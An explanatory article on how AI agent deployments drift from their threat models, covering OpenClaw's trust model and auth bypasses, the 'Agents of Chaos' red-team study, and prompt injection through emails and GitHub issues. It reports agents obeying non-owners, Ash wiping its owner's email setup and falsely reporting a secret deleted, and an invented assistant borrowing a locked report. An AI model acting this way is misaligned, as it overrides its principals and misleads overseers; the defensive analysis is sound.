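# How AI agent deployments drift beyond their designers' threat assumptions

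## What a threat model for an AI agent assumes

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running commands, sending messages or changing files. Its designers make assumptions about who will instruct it, what it will read and which systems it will reach, and they expect someone to monitor what it does. They choose precautions to fit these assumptions. Deployment drift is the growing difference between what the designers assumed and how the agent actually runs months or years later. It often happens without anyone deciding that it should.

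The developer builds the model or the agent product, and the deployer is the person or organisation that sets up an agent, connects it to systems and runs it. The two often don't know each other, so the people who know the threat model's assumptions are frequently not the people who change the conditions those assumptions describe.

### The parts of an agent

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI companies, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a paper on keeping agents within bounds, lists the usual components as a language model, a system prompt that specifies the agent's role, a set of tools, and conventional software (the scaffolding, or harness) that passes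 the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. Some tools only retrieve information, such as a search of an inbox, while others have effects outside the system, such as sending a message. The model works out the sequence of tool calls during the task, from the user's request and whatever it has read so far, so nobody can list beforehand everything the agent will do.

Tools need credentials, which are secret keys or tokens that identify the agent to a mail server or database and determine what the agent can do there. The server receives the same valid token whether the user wanted the action, the model misread something, or an outsider manipulated the model.

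Many agents pause before a consequential step and ask a person to approve it. The protection this gives depends partly on the prompt's wording. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates a prompt that names the email, its recipients and the attachment as a stronger confirmation than a bare "continue?" The protection also depends on someone reading the prompt. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users may click through passively, which leaves only an illusion of oversight. Some prompts offer to store the answer as a grant, a permission that lets later actions proceed without a new approval.

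Designers worry most about prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a candidate who hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. The system may follow that instruction. Programmers can enforce a separation between instructions and data in database software because the software handles them differently. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, without such a separation. David C concludes that developers may never fully cure this weakness and should limit what an agent can do when an injection succeeds. The article takes one rule for this from an exchange between Simon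 Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person, so an agent reading a stranger's email would have no more access than the stranger.

### Threat models, trust models and boundaries

A threat model states what a system's designers want to protect, from whom, and under which assumptions. Drift can make those assumptions false. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the body that sets web standards, defines an assumption as "a condition believed to be true for the threat model to hold", and advises authors to ask what threat would arise if each assumption failed.

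The trust model is the part of a threat model that states which people, machines and content the designers trust, and with what. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) trusts the user but not outside content or tools. It treats the agent itself as "honest but vulnerable", meaning that the agent does not intentionally work against the user but may mistake planted text for a command. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also makes the human user the root of authority, but it treats every agent's model as untrustworthy and assumes that an adversary may control all of the model's output. Protection then has to come from the surrounding infrastructure, which checks identities and limits what each agent may do. This design is more cautious, but it still relies on assumptions, now about the infrastructure. *Delegation Without Trust* says that its design depends on the infrastructure being able to reliably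 authenticate each piece of software. If authentication fails, a thief can use a stolen credential elsewhere.

Designers draw a trust boundary where something untrusted meets something that can act on it, and the system must check the untrusted thing there before letting it have an effect. Shostack + Friends' *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)* reports that learners got stuck on the word "trust", and that the new edition of Adam Shostack's textbook on threat modelling shortens the term to "boundary". The same post points out that people use the word for three things at once: a conceptual location, the policy that should apply there, and the technical system that enforces it. The policy and the enforcement can stop matching, for example when a policy stays on paper after somebody has switched off the filter that enforced it.

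### Five assumptions

Every agent design rests on assumptions about five matters, whether or not anyone writes them down.

A threat model for an AI agent includes assumptions about who can instruct it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives the typical order of precedence as developer, operator (roughly, the deployer), user and environment, where the environment is everything the agent encounters while working. This order is of little use if the designers assumed one user and the agent now has thirty, some with conflicting interests.

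In principle, an AI agent should trust content from its environment, such as web pages and tool results, the least. Chu argues that most agents implicitly treat this content as highly trustworthy, an error the survey calls "principal trust inversion". As a result, anyone whose text reaches the agent may in effect be able to instruct it.

A threat model makes assumptions about which tools, data and credentials the agent can reach. The risk from that access depends partly on what content the agent reads. The Frontier Model Forum cites a rule of thumb known as the "lethal trifecta", which says the danger rises sharply when one agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A deployer whose agent already has two of these may see adding the third as only a small convenience.

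A threat model for an AI agent also makes assumptions about who supervises it. Designers who rely on an approval prompt assume that whoever reads it has the time and knowledge to refuse, while those who rely on logs assume that the logs are good enough to show what happened. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) scored 13 open-source agents on whether an investigator could reconstruct an incident afterwards. Coding agents did best, with a mean of 34.6 out of 100.

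A threat model for an AI agent assumes something about how capable and well behaved the model is. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes attacks on a model and deliberately planted backdoors from the risk that a model nobody has tampered with may still do harm. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. Limited capability can act as a safeguard, but a model too weak to carry out ten steps in a row may be able to do so after the next upgrade.

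Precautions can depend on an assumption that nobody recorded, and that assumption can turn out to be false. A reviewer can usually identify it by asking what would have to be true for each precaution to work.

### What counts as drift

A deployment has drifted when at least one of these five assumptions no longer matches how the agent runs and nobody has revised the threat model. The assumption must have matched, or nearly matched, when the designers relied on it.

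Others have described parts of this drift. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), which covers software written by agents, uses "model gap" for the difference between the environment developers had in mind and the real one. It notes that true assumptions may become false, and recommends making the important ones explicit, monitored and versioned. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly notes that the interfaces and extensions used by agents that operate a computer change after release, and that adequate controls can become outdated without anyone noticing. The closest published concept is agentic authority drift, Dutta and Moharir's term for a change in what a deployed agent is able or permitted to do. A new tool, a broader credential or a dropped approval requirement can cause it even when the model and code don't change.

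Drift is easy to confuse with a defect present at deployment or with an attack. A hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate includes all three. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only at initial deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs. An intruder then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments under an identity that looks legitimate in the logs. The excessive access was a defect from the start, the other agents' growing reliance was drift, and the intrusion was an attack that exploited both weaknesses.

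A change to a deployment, such as giving an agent new users or tools, is not drift if the deployer first examines how it affects the threat model and adjusts the precautions. The change may still be a mistake, but the people running the agent know what they are now assuming. *Continuous TRAIL* (2025), guidance from the security firm Trail of Bits, suggests that teams check whether each change adds a component, such as a third-party integration, and if so enter it in the threat model under the relevant trust zone. It also recommends assigning responsibility for these updates, either through tickets that accompany each new feature or to a named engineer.

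### A year with an email assistant

In an invented case, a solicitor at a forty-person firm starts using an AI assistant in January to sort her email. Only she can instruct it. A filter holds back mail from outside the firm, so the assistant reads only what colleagues write. It can label messages and draft replies but cannot access anything beyond her mailbox, and she approves each reply before it is sent. The model has modest capabilities, and in the developer's tests it stopped and reported whenever it could not finish a task.

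In March a client's urgent message goes missing. The firm's IT administrator switches off the filter to see whether it caused the problem, finds the message, and forgets to switch the filter back on. The solicitor notices that the assistant now sorts client mail too and welcomes the change, but the assumption about whose content the assistant reads is now false.

In May she connects the firm's document store to the assistant because half her replies need an attachment. She has to connect the whole store, although she needs it for only one case. The case closes in June, but the connection stays. The assumption about what the assistant can reach has become false.

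By July the user has approved about six hundred drafts and has not corrected one for two months, so she lets the assistant send routine replies without asking. Her decision is reasonable given the drafts she has seen, but the threat model assumed that a person supervised the assistant by reading every outgoing message, which is no longer true.

In September she goes on leave. Two colleagues take over her clients and she lets them give the assistant instructions, which it carries out with her credentials. Either of them can now ask it what the partners wrote to her about their own appraisals. The assumption about who can instruct it has become false. (OpenClaw, a personal agent with a trust model for one user, is a real instance of this.)

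In November the developer replaces the model with a newer one that can handle longer tasks. A client then asks for a report, but the file is locked, which would have stopped the old model. The new one finds a copy in another team's folder and sends it, including that team's comments. The threat model's assumption about how capable and well behaved the AI model would be is now false.

Suppose that in December a stranger's email arrives containing a prompt injection, and the assistant sends the stranger confidential documents. In January, the filter would have held the email back. If it had got through, the assistant could not have reached the document store, and the solicitor would have seen the draft. The attack depended on the changes made in March, May and July, which together supplied the three members of the trifecta. It did not depend on the new users or the new model, although each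 had created a way for harm to occur without an attacker.

The firm could have arrived at much the same service through reviewed changes. An assistant can reasonably read client mail if a person still approves what it sends. Each step was tolerable compared with the January arrangement, but nobody compared it with the arrangement in place by then.

Dutta and Moharir propose a machine-readable record of an agent's authority, which software compares from one version to the next. They planted 33 changes in the records of their 13 agents, including added tools, removed approvals and new model providers, and the software identified the type of every one. Such a comparison would flag the document store, the lost approval and the new model if somebody had entered them in the record. But Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations, and nobody would have declared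 a filter that the administrator forgot. Deployment drift is also broader than authority drift. It includes changes like the one in September, which would be even harder to catch because the assistant's own permissions stayed the same and only the people instructing it changed.

### Five processes behind the gap

The example runs together five processes that people easily confuse.

Repurposing means using a tool for a purpose or in a setting that its trust model did not cover, as when the colleagues took over a personal assistant. Safety drift occurs when people gradually relax precautions because they see no harm follow, which explains the decision in July. Permission accumulation occurs when total access grows because people grant permissions more often than they withdraw them, as happened on a small scale with the document store. Configuration drift occurs when a running system's settings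 depart from those somebody specified or reviewed, as with the filter that stayed off. Overstepping occurs when the agent goes beyond what anyone authorised during a task, as with the borrowed report.

They can occur together, and a single event may belong to more than one. The July decision, for example, weakened a precaution and also created a grant. They are still worth distinguishing because each has a different remedy. An expiry date on the document store's connection would have ended that access in June, but it would not have made the solicitor read her drafts. An automatic comparison of settings would have found the missing filter but not flagged the two colleagues, whom the solicitor had added on purpose. Limits that the model cannot override would have stopped the borrowed report. For repurposing, much depends on what the developer could have expected users to do. The law covers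 this under "foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that can reasonably be expected from how people behave.

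## A trust model for one user, applied to many: OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. Its creator, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, first released it as Clawdbot. It was briefly called Moltbot before taking its present name at the end of January 2026. It is a good first case of deployment drift because its maintainers wrote down its trust model and revised it in public, while outside researchers recorded how people were running the software.

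The central program, the gateway, runs on the owner's machine (the host). It receives messages from the chat apps and passes them to a language model the owner chooses, along with the chat history and a list of tools. It then carries out the tool calls the model returns, which can include shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

### The stated trust model

In May 2026, OpenClaw's security documentation described a "single-user, personal-assistant model" that assumed one trusted operator for each gateway. Everything inside a gateway lay within one trust boundary. The maintainers did not claim that the software could protect users of the same gateway from each other. They advised anyone who needed that protection to run separate gateways with separate credentials, ideally on separate machines.

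Under this trust model, everyone who can message an agent shares its authority. Suppose an owner lets a flatmate message the agent about the shopping list. The flatmate can also ask it for the contents of the tax folder, because the owner's limits apply to the agent as a whole, not to each sender. The language model might decline, but the maintainers tell deployers to assume somebody can manipulate it.

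The gateway keeps conversations apart with session keys, labels that determine which conversation a message joins. These keys only route messages and, unlike a login, do not authorise the sender. If the flatmate has a separate session, the owner's chat history stays out of the flatmate's conversation, but the agent has the same tools and files in both.

By default, the gateway also runs commands on the host without asking for approval. The maintainers describe this as an intentional choice for a trusted single operator. An owner who has just asked for something gains little from a prompt to confirm it, although the prompt could still catch a mistake by the model or a planted instruction. Once other people can send requests, the same default means that nobody reviews the resulting commands before they run. Owners can turn approvals on, but the maintainers regard them as a check on what the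 owner intended and recommend stronger isolation against hostile users.

Most of the protection therefore depends on controlling who can talk to the agent. When a stranger sends a direct message, most channels reply with a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. The maintainers write that in most failures, "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

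This arrangement has a weakness even with a single user. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reviews OpenClaw's code as of February 2026. It reports that the agent typically runs with all the privileges of the host's user, and that its main session runs outside a sandbox (a restricted environment) by default. OpenClaw treats anyone who can change the gateway's configuration files as a trusted operator, and an agent with those privileges can change them. A planted instruction could therefore, in theory, lead the agent to turn off its own security features. By May 2026 the built-in configuration tool blocked changes to the approval settings, but Eykholt and colleagues consider the exposure intrinsic to any agent that can act as its user.

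### Reports closed as "not vulnerabilities by design"

OpenClaw's maintainers publish a list of the kinds of security report they usually close without action. In May 2026 the list had eight entries. One is prompt injection that does not also get past a login, a policy or a sandbox. Others are attacks that assume hostile users on a shared gateway, and complaints that session keys do not check who the user is.

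The list follows from the trust model. The maintainers define a vulnerability as a way past a boundary that the software is supposed to enforce. The flatmate who reads the tax folder has not crossed one, because the owner put the flatmate on the trusted side. A volunteer project that keeps receiving the same reports needs some such rule, and the list gives deployers fair notice of what they cannot rely on.

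But the list sorts reports by the boundary that failed and not by how much harm resulted. A shared agent can leak a whole team's files without anyone finding what the maintainers would accept as a vulnerability. A deployer who checks only whether OpenClaw has unpatched vulnerabilities will miss this risk entirely. (Whether publishing the warning is enough is a separate question about developers' responsibility.)

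### The localhost rule

Computers reserve a network address, known as localhost or loopback, for connections that begin and end on the same machine. Until late January 2026, the gateway treated connections from this address as the owner's and could approve a new device without asking for proof. The rule depended on the connection coming from a program on the owner's machine, and on the owner being the one using that program. This is sound enough on a laptop with one user, because someone who can already run programs as the owner gains little by also getting into the assistant.

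The rule fails when the owner puts a reverse proxy in front of the gateway. A reverse proxy is a program that accepts outside traffic and forwards it to another program, often on the same machine. When a visitor connects to the proxy, it opens a second connection to the gateway. Since the proxy runs on the host, this second connection comes from localhost. The gateway treats local connections as the owner's, so it could mistake every visitor for the owner.

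People set up such proxies because they wanted to use their assistant away from home. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz's report on scans by the security firm Bitsight, describes users who rented a cloud server and then looked for a way around the error that blocked remote access. The two most common workarounds were a reverse proxy and a setting that turned off the check on the user's device. An owner can do either without deciding to let strangers use the assistant.

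*fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy* (O'Reilly, 2026), a code change dated 26 January 2026, corrected the gateway's rule. The fix relies on the fact that proxies normally attach the visitor's original address. If a connection carries such an address and the owner has not listed the proxy as trusted, the gateway no longer counts the connection as local. If the owner has also turned off authentication, the gateway refuses the connection. O'Reilly also added a warning to the logs, a check in the security audit, and the documentation's first section on reverse proxies. A few days later, according to Cruz, the first release under the name OpenClaw removed the option of running without a password or token.

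The same assumption remained elsewhere in the code. GitLab's advisory *CVE-2026-29613* (17 February 2026) describes an optional messaging plugin that accepted any request from localhost as authenticated, even if the owner had set a password. *CVE-2026-29613 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists versions before 2026.2.12 as affected.

OpenClaw's *Trusted Proxy Auth* (2026) describes a login mode, which the maintainers added on 14 February, in which the gateway relies on a proxy to identify the user. If the proxy ran on the same machine, the owner had to list that machine's own address as trusted, and any other program on the machine could then pass for the proxy. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832* gives 2026.5.18 as the first corrected version, which rejects such connections unless the owner explicitly allows them. As in January, when a stranger could look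 local, the software took a network address as evidence of who was connecting.

These repairs also show that the maintainers were willing to depart from their trust model. Trusting localhost had been a deliberate design choice, and they could have told users not to run proxies, but they changed the software because people were running proxies anyway.

### How many gateways strangers could reach

Several organisations scanned the internet for OpenClaw gateways in early 2026. Their totals differ partly because they used different methods.

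Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. The company searched for web pages with the control panel's title. Its published search used the Clawdbot and Moltbot titles, so it would have missed panels already titled OpenClaw.

Cruz and colleagues at Bitsight instead probed the software's default port (a numbered entry point for network connections) across the whole internet every day. They counted more than 30,000 distinct instances between 27 January and 8 February. This cumulative total includes instances that were online for only a day and excludes gateways on other ports. Another scan, reported in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, found many such gateways on the two standard web ports, often behind reverse proxies.

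On 9 February, SecurityScorecard, a security rating firm, reported 40,214 exposed OpenClaw instances at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The firm identified them by the control panel's icon and by names in security certificates and domain records. Its running count soon passed 135,000. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* contrasts this growth with the usual fall in exposure as people patch a known vulnerability. Here, new users were arriving faster than existing ones were securing their gateways.

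A public "watchboard" has since produced larger totals. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* reports 250,586 instances, and Feedbagel's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* later reports 605,904. Neither figure has a clear date, and the second has no stated method, so they are weak evidence for anything beyond continued growth.

All these totals count gateways that strangers could reach, whether or not they could use them. A reachable gateway accepts connections from the internet but normally requires a password or token before doing anything else. The watchboard therefore records authentication status separately. Censys found that most of the accessible instances still required a token.

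A login requirement did not always provide much protection, however. Cruz found that the gateway accepted a single letter as a password. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, which checks SecurityScorecard's claims against OpenClaw's code, notes that 78% of the instances the firm found were running versions from before the final name change. Those versions still let owners turn authentication off, but the scan does not show how many did.

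An intruder may also get in through a known software flaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine, SecurityScorecard considered 63% of deployments vulnerable and found 12,812 instances where an outsider could run code on the host. SecurityScorecard's own article gives the vulnerable share as 35.4%. The firm updated its figures every fifteen minutes, which might explain the difference. None of these sources gives a count of gateways that a stranger could use without a password.

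Sources also disagree about whether OpenClaw was open to outside connections by default. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reported that the software accepted connections on all network interfaces "out of the box", and Techzine reported the same. Censys wrote that OpenClaw listened only for local connections by default.

The code and documentation strongly indicate that a regular OpenClaw installation listens only locally by default, while container images default to an exposed setting. In O'Reilly's January change, the security audit treats a gateway with no setting as local-only. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* found the same default for ordinary installations of version 2026.2.6-3, but a network-wide default in the configuration file for Docker, which runs software in isolated containers.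 The analysis is not reliable on every point, since it states that tools need human confirmation by default, which OpenClaw's documentation contradicts. However, OpenClaw's *Security*, the overview page of the project's reorganised documentation, confirms both network defaults.

Exposing a regular installation counts as drift, because someone had to change a setting or add a proxy before outsiders could connect. A container installation could be exposed from its first day, so an owner who expected a private assistant could be wrong without anything having changed.

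### Twenty people and six agents

The scans show that outsiders could reach many gateways, but they don't show what happens when several people instruct the same agent. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested this with six OpenClaw agents in *Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, and two (Doug and Mira) used Claude Opus 4.6.

Each agent ran on its own virtual machine and had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. The agents had email accounts, permanent storage and unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights. They could also rewrite the files containing their own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents by email and on Discord, a group chat service, and tried to make them fail.

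In many of the eleven failures the paper describes, an agent acted for someone who had no authority over it. The agents Doug and Mira listed, created and transferred files for people other than their owner, as long as the request did not look harmful. Ash gave one researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine. Jarvis refused a direct request for a social security number but handed over the whole email containing it.

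Ash also destroyed its owner's email setup while trying to help someone else. A researcher who was not the owner asked it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its email client after the researcher agreed. This cut off its access to the mailbox, and the owner had to set it up again. Ash reported that the secret had been deleted, but the email was still on the provider's server.

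Other failures concerned identity. A researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the account number did not match and refused to comply. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and deleted its memory and instruction files. In another case, Ash stored a link to a set of rules that a researcher could still edit. It later followed rules the researcher had added, including one to remove people from the server.

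Some requests used up the owner's resources. A researcher told two agents to respond to each other, and they continued for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. Ten large attachments stopped an email server from working.

The agents also resisted misuse in several cases. One rejected more than fourteen variations of commands disguised as system settings or administrator messages. Another refused to forge the sender's address on an email. Jarvis, which had already disclosed private emails, refused to edit the stored copies even though it had technical access to them.

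Doug and Mira both rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and to have lost control of the owner's accounts. Shapira and colleagues consider this success fragile because the agents checked the claim by asking the Discord account that the sender had said was stolen. On another occasion, Doug warned Mira that a researcher's requests about files followed a suspicious pattern, but Mira had already complied with a request that Doug had refused. The agents responded differently to that request even though they had the same owner and used the same model, so a single refusal or failure is a poor guide to what an agent will usually do.

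Shapira and colleagues state that they wanted to establish that such failures can happen, for which one clear example is enough, and did not try to estimate failure rates. The study had no control group, such as identical agents that answered only their owners or had fewer tools, so it cannot show how much of the trouble came from having many users and how much from the broad access, the models or the immature software. The researchers were also looking for weaknesses, did not record every unsuccessful attempt, and upgraded OpenClaw partway through.

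The false display name case is the closest to a controlled comparison, because the channel changed while the researcher, the agent and the borrowed name stayed the same. It suggests that Ash's earlier refusal depended on information that did not carry over into the new conversation, though this is only one episode with one model.

The experiment also placed the agents outside OpenClaw's stated trust model, since people trying to cause harm shared an agent with its owner. The maintainers could have closed many of the cases as reports of unsupported use. The study is therefore better evidence of what can happen when people use OpenClaw outside its trust model than of whether OpenClaw enforces the boundaries it promises.

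Letting several people share an OpenClaw agent departs from its one-user trust model, which is risky partly because the agent may obey the wrong person. Shapira and colleagues argue that current agents have no reliable representation of whom they serve and what they owe to everyone else, and that they tend to satisfy whoever is most urgent, recent or forceful. OpenClaw's gateway also doesn't give each person sharing an agent separate tool permissions. If neither the software nor the language model can reliably tell the owner's authority from a visitor's, the visitor has the owner's authority in practice.

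### From one user to a trusting team

By September 2026, the maintainers had widened the stated scope. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports "a single operator or a mutually trusting team" on each gateway. For organisations that host several customers or groups, it recommends a separate gateway "cell" for each tenant (a party whose data and users must stay apart from the others).

The change is smaller than it appears, because the May documentation already accepted a company-shared agent if its users were all within one trust boundary, such as a single team, and used it only for business. It advised such teams to give the agent a dedicated machine and its own accounts, and to keep personal accounts off that machine. By September, this exception had become part of the main definition. The later text also describes named roles that limit what each teammate's connection can do, but the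 maintainers call these "collaboration guardrails" and do not offer them as isolation between tenants.

A gateway is still one trust boundary, and the consequences of sharing one are now more explicit. By default, any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can read and message every agent's sessions on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. The maintainers now list ten kinds of reports that they close, up from eight, and one of the additions covers this default. For a single user, one of their agents can read what they told another. In a team, an agent working for one person may be able to read what a colleague asked the assistant about their own sick leave, which the colleague may not have agreed to even if the two trust each other at work.

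Updating the documentation brought the stated trust model closer to how people were using the software, which is part of the remedy for drift, but it did not change any existing deployment. A five-person team that had shared a personal assistant on its members' own accounts since January might have found in September that this kind of use was now supported. The update would not have changed the team's risk, and the team would still have to check whether its precautions suited five users.

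### Five colleagues and a stranger's email

Suppose five colleagues at an events company share one OpenClaw agent. They trust each other completely, and nobody else can message the agent. It can read their shared files and send email. One of them receives a long message from an unknown supplier, pastes it into the chat and asks for a summary. The message contains a hidden instruction to send the company's client list to an outside address.

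The team fits the September description of a supported deployment, and no outsider has permission to message the agent. The sender check correctly passes because a colleague sent the message. But the stranger wrote part of what the agent reads, and the agent may follow the stranger's instructions. OpenClaw's May documentation warned that prompt injection can reach an agent through emails, attachments and pasted text even if only one person can message it.

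Whether the deployment has drifted depends on what the colleagues assumed. If they expected the agent to read only what they wrote, the deployment drifted the first time one of them pasted in outside text, even though its membership never changed. If they expected outside email and chose their precautions accordingly, they had already accepted the risk of this attack. Either way, the maintainers would probably close a report of the attack, since the instruction bypassed no login, policy or sandbox.

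The same email could deceive an assistant with one user, but sharing the assistant among five people increases the risk. A stranger's text has more opportunities to get in, and a successful instruction can reach whatever all five have connected. Each colleague therefore depends on how carefully the other four handle their email. "Mutually trusting" means only that the colleagues trust each other's intentions, which does not help them spot an instruction they cannot see.

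Willison and Bista's rule of thumb gives a clearer answer here than the trust model does: while the agent reads the supplier's email, it should be able to do only what the supplier could do. OpenClaw's documentation suggests a similar approach, in which a separate agent without tools reads the untrusted text and passes a summary to the main agent. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the summary could still repeat the hidden instruction.

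OpenClaw can also filter out quoted text and earlier messages from people who are not on the owner's list, but it keeps them by default. That filter would probably not help with the supplier's email, because the pasted text arrives as part of the colleague's own message. Giving each colleague a separate gateway would not prevent the injection either, but if each gateway held only that colleague's files and credentials, the stranger could reach one person's work instead of five people's.

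## Why tools built for trusted settings are put to other uses

Many OpenClaw owners exposed their assistants so they could use them away from home. People have also used other tools outside their intended settings, sometimes years before AI agents existed. Comparing these cases helps test explanations that we can't distinguish from a single case.

Repurposing takes a tool outside its trust model, but it differs from intentional misuse. Suppose a company builds an agent that answers its engineers' questions from internal design notes, and a manager who likes it puts it on the public help page. The manager has repurposed the agent, whereas an employee who asks it for trade secrets to sell is intentionally misusing it. The employee knows the use is wrong and will probably hide it, while the manager may announce the new help page to the whole company. A warning or penalty might deter the employee,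 but the manager has no harmful purpose to deter.

Repurposing a product also differs from extending it in the ordinary way. A company is extending the agent if it first removes the confidential notes and tests the agent with hostile questions, because it has then revised the trust model to fit the new use. Customers might see the same help page in both cases.

### Databases on the open internet

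Redis is a database that keeps its data in memory so that websites can retrieve it quickly. Its documentation describes it as "designed to be accessed by trusted clients inside trusted environments". Redis did not require a password by default, which made it quick to set up and was reasonable if only a company's own servers could connect.

In 2015, Redis's creator, who writes as antirez, complained about reports of small security flaws in software that was "totally insecure if exposed to the outside world". To make the point, antirez published a serious attack on Redis that took only a few minutes to find. In a later account, antirez regretted giving unskilled attackers a way into thousands of open Redis servers, and described looking for a simpler protection to make amends.

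Redis therefore added protected mode in version 3.2. If the owner has neither set a password nor chosen which network addresses to listen on, Redis answers only programs on the same machine. It sends anyone else an error message that explains how to configure it properly. In the feature's documentation, Redis's developers predicted a serious decrease in security problems, but acknowledged that an administrator could ignore the message and switch the protection off.

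MongoDB, another popular database, once accepted connections from any network its host was attached to. Severalnines, a database management company, says researchers at Saarland University found around 40,000 MongoDB servers open to the internet about two years before the ransom attacks of early 2017. Fortuna (2017) describes those attacks in *How to secure MongoDB instances to avoid ransom attacks*. From 20 December 2016, an intruder copied the contents of open databases, deleted them and left a ransom note. Other groups followed, one of which hit nearly 16,000 databases. The attacks took no unusual skill, because anyone could reach the databases and their administrator accounts had no password. By 10 January, Bonderud (2017) had reported more than 28,000 affected databases. Trend Micro's *Hacking Groups Attack More than 20 Thousand MongoDB Databases* later put the total for that wave at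 40,000 or more and described a new wave in which one group hit 22,000 servers.

MongoDB already had a partly safer default when this happened. Since version 2.6.0, Fortuna notes, it had come with a configuration file that limited it to local connections. Servers running older versions, or started without that file, did not have this limit by default. Version 3.6, released in late 2017, made local-only connections the default for the program itself. TNW's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017) quotes the company's technology chief, Eliot Horowitz, as saying users would now have to turn on networking explicitly. Ottenheimer (2017), who led product security at MongoDB, called the principle "safe by default".

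It is hard to say how much these defaults achieved. TNW expected the problem to disappear, but that was a forecast made before the release. For Redis there are several scans:

- Fiebig and Feldmann, in *A One-Year Perspective on Exposed In-memory Key-Value Stores*, tracked about 200,000 exposed servers running Redis or a similar product, memcached. The number kept rising over the year, and even severe security problems led to only temporary falls.
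- Softpedia reported 6,338 compromised Redis servers at a time when 3.2.1 was the newest version. They ran 106 different versions, including 3.2.1, which had protected mode.
- Rapid7 (2020) found many exposed servers running version 3.0.504, which predates protected mode. It attributed them largely to badly secured instances of one cloud provider's database service. The third most common version was 5.0.8, the newest at the time of the scan.
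- Trend Micro found 8,000 Redis servers in 2020 that had neither a password nor encryption.

A new default doesn't protect a server that nobody upgrades, and an owner who wants outside connections can override it. Both seem to have happened. But the scans used different methods, and the number of Redis installations was changing, so they can't be used to estimate how many servers would have been open without protected mode. Protected mode may have prevented most new exposures and still left thousands of servers open.

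### Coding agents and strangers' issues

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code were made for a programmer's terminal, where the person typing the requests owns the machine and can watch what happens. Programmers have since attached them to projects on GitHub, a site for storing and discussing code. The site's GitHub Actions service runs automated jobs, called workflows, in response to events in a project, such as someone opening an issue to report a bug or make a request. In a public project, anyone with an account can normally open an issue.

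A popular project may receive more issues than its maintainers can read, so an agent that sorts them saves work. In September 2025, GitHub (2025) promoted components that label new issues and check them and their comments for spam, along with a template that users could adapt for other tasks.

According to Anthropic's early security page, only users with write access to a project could trigger Anthropic's version, Claude Code Action. Such users can already change the project's code, so they gain little by manipulating the agent. By October 2025, the page also described an option for admitting users without write access and labelled it "RISKY". RyotaK (2026) reports in *Poisoning Claude Code* that the documentation advised using this option only for workflows with extremely limited permissions.

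Anthropic's official example for sorting issues nevertheless turned the option on for everyone. A comment in the file explained that the workflow needed it if people without write access were to create issues. It did need it, since an issue-sorting agent that ignores strangers is of little use to a public project. But using the agent this way required the designers to give up the assumption that had made it safe. RyotaK reports that many projects inherited the setting from the example. Anthropic closed several ways secrets could leak after RyotaK reported the problem in January 2026, but RyotaK still advises against using the option at all.

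On 21 December 2025, Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, added a workflow that used Claude to analyse GitHub issues. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says that any GitHub user could trigger it by opening an issue, and that Claude could run shell commands. In the terminal, the agent had taken instructions from a programmer working on their own machine, but in the workflow it could take them from anyone who opened an issue.

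Cline's one precaution was to let the workflow read the project's code and edit its issues, but not change the code or publish anything. This precaution relied on another assumption, that a job with few permissions could not affect a job with many. But the sorting workflow shared temporary storage with a nightly job that held the credentials for publishing Cline's software, so a stranger who took control of the agent could reach those credentials indirectly.

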